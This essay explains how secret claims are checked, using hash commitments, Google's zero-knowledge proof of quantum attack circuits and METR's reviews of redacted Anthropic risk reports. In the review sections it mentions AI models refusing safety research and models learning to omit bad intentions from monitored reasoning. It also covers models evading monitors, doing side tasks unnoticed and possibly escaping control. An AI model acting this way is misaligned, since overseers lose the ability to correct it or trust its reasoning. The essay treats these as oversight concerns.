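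Anthropic used hash commitments in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. The company's researchers were reporting the flaws privately to developers, who had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published SHA-3 hashes of some flaws and attacks, and promised to replace the hashes later with links to the documents.

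One of these hashes stands for a flaw in a program that keeps several virtual computers separate on one machine. The researchers didn't name the program, but they said that the flaw let one virtual computer corrupt memory outside its own area, and that the model had failed to turn this into a working attack. A full bug report is much harder to guess than a title, so guessing is a smaller danger here.

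When Anthropic opens a commitment, readers can check that it had the report in April and didn't copy it from the developer's announcement. Until then they learn very little, because they can't tell from a hash whether the text behind it describes a serious flaw or something trivial. But they can keep a list of the hashes and notice if Anthropic never opens some of them.

Anyone who makes commitments should have them all recorded in one numbered list. Suppose Ines is unsure how her project will turn out, so she commits to ten contradictory accounts of it and opens only the one that proves correct. She would seem to have known the outcome all along. But if she had promised to put all her commitments in that list, everyone would see the nine she never opened.

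Commitments can also hide that a secret exists. If Ines published one only when she found something hazardous, each new hash would reveal a discovery. She could instead publish one on the first of every month, committing to "nothing to report" in most months. If she included a fresh random string each time, outsiders couldn't tell the empty commitments from the others. Years later she could open them all, giving her funder a track record of what she had withheld and when, which secrecy usually prevents.

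### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Ines could commit to a method that doesn't work, because a commitment doesn't show that the text is true. A zero-knowledge proof is designed to show that a statement is true.

Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he did. If she can see a difference, she will be right every time, but if she is bluffing, she will be right only half the time, and her chance of getting 20 in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he should believe her, but he still has no idea which ball is red.

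Modern zero-knowledge proofs work for computer programs and don't need a back-and-forth between the prover and the checker. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a simple example, a program that takes two secret numbers and publishes their sum. The prover runs it on 2 and 3, and special software produces a proof that the program ran correctly and that the sum was 5. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

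Each step a processor takes follows from the previous step by a fixed rule, so the software can turn a run of the program into equations. The proof shows that the prover has numbers that satisfy all of them. Producing the proof takes much more computing than running the program.

### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI and their collaborators used such a proof for a real secret. They had found how a future quantum computer could use fewer resources to break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the resources the attack would need but omits the circuits, which are the lists of operations the computer would carry out.

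A person who owns bitcoin has a secret number, and the matching public key is a fixed point on an elliptic curve multiplied by that number. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the secret number from the public key. Nobody has a big enough machine yet, so the threat depends on how big it would have to be and how long the calculation would take.

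Researchers measure the size in logical qubits. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and a logical qubit is a reliable one made from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. They measure the time mostly in Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, which is trivial on a laptop but slow and resource-intensive on a quantum computer.

The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the computation. Google had two circuits for this step, one using at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

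The full attack repeats this step. It has to process two 256-bit numbers, 16 bits at a time, which makes 32 additions, but known shortcuts remove four of them. Each of the remaining 28 also needs three lookups in a table of 65,536 points, at a cost of one gate per entry. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates

and the other circuit comes to about 64 million. Each also needs 16 extra qubits. The paper rounds these up, giving totals of at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. It estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either version in minutes, roughly a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates.

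The secret input to the proof was the circuit, and the public program tested it. The program first published the circuit's hash, which committed Google to that circuit. It then ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because the point addition, unlike the rest of the attack, hardly relies on quantum effects.

Google couldn't pick easy inputs, because the program calculated them from the circuit itself. Altering the circuit in any way would produce a new set. A cheat could keep altering a faulty circuit and hope to get lucky, but if the circuit is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is at most

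0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

or about one in 10^39. A circuit that is wrong less often than that is good enough, because Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, points out that the proof doesn't cover the other parts of the attack or how small errors build up over 28 additions. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on hardware that nobody has built. These gaps are fairly small, since the missing parts are standard and already published, but readers have to fill them by ordinary reasoning. The firm still thought the evidence was good enough to tell its clients to design all new systems to withstand quantum computers.

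### The forged proof

In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked a cryptography mailing list whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack. Marin Ivezic replied that the proof was arguably a stronger check than peer review for this type of claim.

Less than two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs it had found in Google's testing program to publish a proof that beat Google's on every measure. Its circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, but the proof appeared to show a circuit with none and 1,164 qubits. One bug stopped the program from counting the Toffoli gates, and another let the circuit erase information in a way that no real quantum circuit can.

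The proof was mathematically valid and showed that Google's program had run on some secret input and reported those numbers, but the program had bugs. Google has since fixed them, and its own circuits and scientific claims were unaffected.

A forger could have claimed a circuit with two million Toffoli gates, slightly fewer than Google's 2.1 million, and readers would have had little reason to doubt it, though nobody would have believed a claim of zero. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs "redistribute" the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write the proof software. That is often an improvement, because outsiders can inspect software. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its testing program with good instructions.

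Babbush and colleagues acknowledged another weakness in the proof. It relies on elliptic curves itself, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it. They answered that no such computer exists. That was reasonable in March, but the warnings of December 2026 suggest that ordinary computers may also be able to attack some curves. If so, people should trust new proofs of this type less. Google's would still be fairly convincing, because a forger would have needed such an attack by the spring.

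### Two months of secrecy

At the start of June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits that did the same job as Google's with about 1.5% more qubits but fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, released the design and the code, as earlier researchers in the field had done, and left the argument about whether to publish to others.

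*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports that in September an open competition to improve the circuits produced a design with fewer qubits and fewer gates than any of the earlier ones, although the teams don't count qubits and gates in quite the same way.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
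| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail* | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Schrottenloher's work is good evidence that Google had told the truth. It also ended the secrecy, about two months after it began.

### Google's case and Gidney's reply

Google's quantum researchers used to publish such circuits in full, including in their work on breaking RSA. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains why they stopped. They didn't want to give attackers instructions, but they thought people needed to know what resources an attack would require, because anyone who overestimates them may put off switching to safer encryption. They also thought an unsupported claim could do damage, since cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and a baseless scare can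 undermine it. The proof was meant to support their claim without revealing the circuits, and they urged other teams to do the same.

The paper argues that elliptic curves are so hard to replace that delaying disclosure much longer than the few months usual for software flaws is justified.

Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, had found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher's paper came out. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalled that he had meant to publish it as usual, but others questioned whether that was wise, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. He agreed readily, partly because he thinks such proofs are cool. He now thinks researchers should "just publish openly".

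Gidney's first reason is that keeping one secret requires keeping others. The most computationally demanding step in adding two points is a multiplication, and four months before the announcement his team had published a better way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and made the connection. To protect the circuits, Google would also have had to withhold that paper, and perhaps others that used the same trick. Ines would have a similar problem if her method also improved three projects that she wanted to publish.

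He also argued that announcing a secret attracts people to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The paper led directly to the competition.

Knowing that a solution exists also helps rivals find it. Gidney mentioned George Dantzig, a student who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Bostrom made the same point about idea hazards. A zero-knowledge proof increases this risk because rivals then know the claim isn't a bluff.

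Gidney's last worry was that criminals and governments could learn from the proof whom to threaten. If working quantum computers existed, he wrote, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. A researcher could publish the proof anonymously, since it is equally valid whoever made it. But few people can do this work, so there would be few suspects.

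The timing supports Gidney to some extent. He had the improvement for most of a year and nobody else published it, but somebody matched it two months after the announcement. However, this is only one case, and other researchers were already close. Days after Google's paper, a separate team published a way to save space in the same part of the attack, according to Trail of Bits.

Google's argument also depends on how long the secret lasts. Nobody could have used the circuits in April or May, because nobody had a machine to run them on. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until such machines existed, and only if some people still hadn't switched by then. Google plans to finish its own switch in 2029. The secret would have had to last for years, and Gidney hadn't expected it to survive until the end of 2026.

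The proof was still much better than an unsupported claim. A team that has firmly decided to withhold a method should probably publish such a proof if it can accept the extra attention. Gidney mostly objects to announcing a result while withholding the method, and those objections would apply equally to an announcement with no proof.

### Claims that no program can check

Suppose Ines wants to convince her funder with a zero-knowledge proof. She could write a program that trains a model with her secret method, measures the model's quality and counts the operations. In principle she could then prove that her method needs only a tenth of the usual computing power, but producing the proof would take far too much computation. Google's proof covered a few billion processor steps, and training even a small language model takes many millions of times more.

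Her main problem is that a proof has to state what it proves, and making the proof easier to produce wouldn't change that. Her proof would hide the method but reveal to every rival that a tenfold saving exists, which is what she is trying to keep quiet. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore much less useful when the reason for the secrecy is also secret.

The same difficulty applies to the weaknesses mentioned in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI. If the companies could already break a certain kind of key, they could prove it without special software by finding the secret number behind a public key that a sceptic had chosen. If the attack still requires too much computation to run, they could publish a proof of how much it requires, as Google did. But either proof would reveal which algorithm is weak. A commitment that included a random string would keep the algorithm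 secret, but it wouldn't reassure anyone until the companies opened it.

Some claims are too vague to prove. No program can test "this is dangerous", because the answer depends on who would use the result, how soon others would find it and how quickly defenders would respond. A researcher can replace the vague claim with a precise one, such as "this circuit needs fewer than 1,200 qubits", and prove that. People still have to decide whether such a circuit is dangerous enough to hide. Gidney agreed to withhold the circuits and later decided that open publication was better, though he knew exactly what they could do both times.

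## Outside reviewers who see what the public cannot

A company that can neither publish its evidence nor prove its claim can still show the evidence to an outsider. The outsider signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the restricted material, asks questions and writes an assessment. The company usually checks the assessment for secrets before it is published. The Cryptography Incident Review Group played this role when it read drafts of Anthropic's lattice papers.

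Ines, the researcher with the cheaper training method, could show it to an engineer her funder trusts. If the engineer reports that the result is real and worth hiding, the funder has to judge the engineer instead of Ines. That helps only if the funder knows the engineer better, or if the engineer has less to gain from the secrecy than Ines does.

In AI, the best-documented reviews of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the most capable models. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its own models pose low risk.

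### What a reviewer has to disclose

Readers of an outside reviewer's verdict need to know what the reviewer saw and what the company refused to show. They also need to know who could change or block the review, whether anyone did, and who paid for the work. The reviewer should also say whether the redactions seemed justified and whether the conclusions depend on anything hidden.

If a company can block reviews, the endorsements it publishes are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose outsiders think there is an 80% chance that a company's safety argument is sound, and a reviewer would endorse 95% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. A published endorsement should raise their confidence to about 93%. But if the company quietly hires three such reviewers, who make their mistakes independently, and blocks every unfavourable review, an unsound argument will get at least one endorsement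 66% of the time. An endorsement should then raise confidence only to 86%, but readers who don't know about the blocked reviews can't correct for them.

The remedy is to announce the review before anyone knows how it will turn out. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto the review but let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from which companies could withdraw without the public being told, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

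METR says it is funded by donations and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. AI companies have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure usage. This creates a smaller conflict than a fee would, but much of METR's work depends on the access.

### The 2025 pilot

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how METR reached that view.

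On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft with its proposed redactions. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions it wanted the company to confirm. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability, and whether the model had unusual features METR didn't know about.

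One item concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and the monitors will miss them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

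This was probably the review's most useful result. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, which it found because someone with access asked a follow-up question. Members of the public couldn't have asked that question because they never saw the first answer. They still can't see it, since METR was allowed to print its questions but not Anthropic's replies.

METR was much less able to catch a deliberate lie. It asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's staff read the checklist answers so that they could object to false ones, and it got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By publication it had interviewed only one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies. If one employee in ten would recognise a particular false answer, one interview has a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten interviews have a 65% chance. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of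 how much more computation had gone into the newer model. It acknowledged at the time that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

METR judged the redactions by what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details about training, and had marked where each cut occurred. METR confirmed this, so readers knew that the unmarked parts were complete.

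The fourth test is the most useful to outsiders, because they can ignore a redaction that hides nothing important. METR found that two of the redacted items mattered: the estimate of the increase in computation and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and the final report told readers that METR had received this information. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the information itself.

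Anthropic also checked METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR understood informally that the check was meant to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions. But the two organisations had already exchanged several drafts, and METR's list of significant problems had shrunk from six to three. Readers couldn't tell how much of that drop came from Anthropic fixing its report and how much from Anthropic persuading METR to change its mind.

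### Evidence that was never in the report

METR was more open about this in March 2026, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It kept a separate review of the first draft and listed in an appendix the objections it had dropped after Anthropic revised the report. Two of those objections were significant. METR also disclosed that it had reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

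Anthropic made five redactions in its report, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four were for "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the redacted passages with little harm to itself. These complaints are small, but readers of the public version could not have made them because they can't see the redacted text.

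The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions, but private correspondence with Anthropic had more. METR asked over two dozen questions, and some of the answers persuaded it to drop or soften an objection. For example, METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic's private explanation satisfied METR, but readers learned only that an explanation existed.

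Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

A redaction mark shows only that someone removed words from a document, so the report has no marks for the facts in the correspondence, which Anthropic never wrote into it. In Pozen's terms, the redacted passages are shallow secrets, while those facts would have stayed deep secrets if METR hadn't mentioned them. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included them in the report.

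The same gap was larger in METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The report had no marked redactions, so a reader who judged openness by redactions would have thought it the most open of the three, but METR relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. In May, METR (2026) published this review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

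### When the hidden evidence was worse

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. METR reviewed the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

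The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

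An honest company could easily produce this result. Suppose it has ten instructive examples of a model misbehaving, and its monitors caught six. It can safely publish those six. But an attacker, or a future model, could learn from any of the four misses how to avoid the monitors, so the company withholds three of them. Each redaction is reasonable by itself, but together they leave readers with six catches in seven cases, or 86%, when the true rate was 60%.

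Outsiders should expect the examples a company redacts for security to be less flattering than the ones it publishes, because failures are more dangerous to publish than successes. This is only a tendency, since Anthropic's private explanation about refusals in March counted in its favour.

A reviewer can correct for much of this without revealing any example, by saying which way the hidden evidence points. Jurkovic and colleagues did this for the monitoring. An attacker can learn from their statement that the monitors have more gaps than the public report implies, but not where the gaps are. The statement is more useful to a reader, who could not otherwise have known whether to raise or lower her estimate.

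Commercial redactions can mislead in the same direction. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which was described as more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of a speedup of 1.1, so the public wording was accurate but left out what a worried reader most needed to know, that the estimate was close to two.

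METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A verdict with most of the evidence removed

On the same day, METR published its own study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that the team wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

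METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

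Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had earlier answered questions about its exit agreements, defended the decision. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

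He may well be right, but as with Google DeepMind's delayed papers, a company that cared only about its lead would have hidden the same things. METR saw the hidden evidence and could have said whether the safety reason justified hiding it. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it. In 2025 METR had judged whether the redactions struck a fair balance, and readers needed that judgement more in November 2026, when the redactions were much larger.

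| METR's work on Anthropic | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What METR said about hidden evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Publication check; no changes | Redactions justified on balance |
| March 2026, sabotage | Veto and redaction; one minor point reworded | Redactions had little influence on conclusions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Veto and redaction; neither used | Withheld examples made monitoring look weaker |
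| November 2026, speed of research | Redaction; used heavily | Most of the best evidence removed |

The table shows that METR disclosed more about its limits over time, while the public could see less of the evidence. The public may have seen less because the evidence became more valuable to competitors. A detail about how Anthropic trained a model in 2025 would have helped a competitor somewhat, but an explanation of how to double the pace of research would help far more.

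### Company approval and government testers

In August 2025 METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. Readers could infer that OpenAI was willing to see the report published, but the disclosure was hard to use because they couldn't tell whether the review had changed anything. METR later began stating what the company had removed and whether it mattered, so readers can adjust for it.

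Government testers can often see material that a company would hesitate to show a nonprofit, and they can combine it with classified information about threats. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, with the developers' cooperation. It has said that it will publish only some of its results and that it keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. In 2024 it published results for five models under colour names, so readers learned what the models could do but not which company had made each one.

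As a result, the public often hears about the institute's findings from the company whose models it tested. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, for instance, mentioned that the institute had seen earlier models refuse safety research especially often. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the company passed on the most important finding or a convenient one. The institute could state, for each model, whether the developer summarized its findings fairly, without releasing anything sensitive.

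A government tester also has no need to please investors or donors, but it needs developers to keep cooperating, and its ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country. As with the NSA, outsiders cannot tell whether its silence is due to security, diplomacy or embarrassment.

### Rules on explaining a redaction

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents, but lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

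The words "as far as the concern permits" allow for the possibility that stating a reason would reveal some of the withheld content. A company might write "we removed two paragraphs on how our monitors work, because they would help someone evade them". If even that reveals too much, the company can say less, but it decides how much less, and the public can't check that decision. Keeping the full text is therefore the stronger safeguard, because an investigator could later compare it with the company's description.

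Anthropic's footnotes from March 2026 are an example of this kind of labelling. They were short, and METR found them mostly accurate. A label such as "intellectual property protection" gives the reason for a redaction but little information about what kind of material was removed. The same label could apply to a training method, a budget or an embarrassing test result, as long as a competitor might want to see it.

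The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies more on a regulator. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which a company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. The code doesn't require companies to mark or explain each removal, so the public may not know where the cuts are.

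New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have let developers publish redacted safety plans while giving the state's attorney general nearly the full text on request. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

All these rules apply to documents that a developer has to write, so they would not have covered the facts that Anthropic gave METR only in correspondence. A rule could cover those too by requiring the developer to state whether it knows of unpublished evidence that would significantly change a reader's view of the risk. The developer could still answer dishonestly, but making a false statement is riskier for the developer than leaving something out.

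### Reviewers who need to be invited back

Many people doubt that a reviewer can be independent of a company that decides whether to give her access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Reuters had also found that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR has described how its relationships with companies shaped some of its judgement calls in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

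METR's record counts against the simplest version of this worry. In May 2026 METR published its finding that an Anthropic report didn't support the report's own conclusion, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware and office space, though customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models stayed off limits. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto findings about risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

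METR criticized one company and kept its access, but that company had publicly promised outside scrutiny and would have looked bad if it had removed METR. A less well-known reviewer would have less protection. NDTV reported that Anthropic plans three levels of access, and that evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, started at that level, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and publication rights after the review. Because Anthropic will decide after seeing the review, SecureBio has an incentive to make it favorable, though it may well ignore that incentive.

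A government could weaken this dependence by choosing the reviewers itself, or by requiring companies to admit any reviewer who meets a published standard. Companies would rightly object that each additional person with access could leak information. They could reduce that risk by admitting fewer reviewers for longer, as Anthropic has done with METR's six reviewers.

### Secrets on both sides

A confidentiality agreement binds the reviewer to the same secrecy she is supposed to check. If two reviewers saw the hidden evidence and disagreed, they could tell the public only that they disagreed. Cotra (2026) objects more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that everyone knows,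 so investors mostly have to trust her to apply them properly. A reviewer such as METR also has to decide what the evidence means. Cotra argues that nobody can develop proper standards for this while the evidence and the reasoning stay hidden.

This is a good argument against relying on reviewers permanently, but it doesn't show that a review is worse than nothing. Without METR, readers of the August report would have had no reason to doubt the monitoring. Companies could partly answer the objection by setting dates to release redacted evidence. Details of how a model was trained lose much of their value to competitors within a few years, and other researchers could then check whether METR had read them correctly.

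Outside reviewers also keep secrets. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only within a small internal group. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies and makes leaks less likely. But the policy also covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, which outsiders need to know about to judge its independence. Its promise to disclose unresolved conflicts in each report is therefore important, although readers have to trust METR to recognise them.

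Testers also need to keep their questions secret from developers, as the FrontierMath dispute showed, and developers don't want to hand their models to testers. Both secrets are legitimate, but under the usual arrangement one side has to reveal its secret to the other.

In 2025 Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, described tools that let an outsider test a model while both sides keep their material private. One is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer sends in its model and the tester sends in her questions, both encrypted. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, so each side can confirm that the program will do only what they agreed. The enclave then decrypts the model and questions, runs the test and releases the score without revealing the model to the tester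 or the questions to the developer.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the program for bugs, as people had to with Google's zero-knowledge proof. A score can also leak information if the tester runs thousands of slightly different tests, so the two sides have to agree on a limit to the number of tests. An enclave is best suited to questions that a program can score. It could measure how often Anthropic's monitors catch secret test cases, but it couldn't have produced the follow-up question that made Anthropic recheck its answer in 2025.
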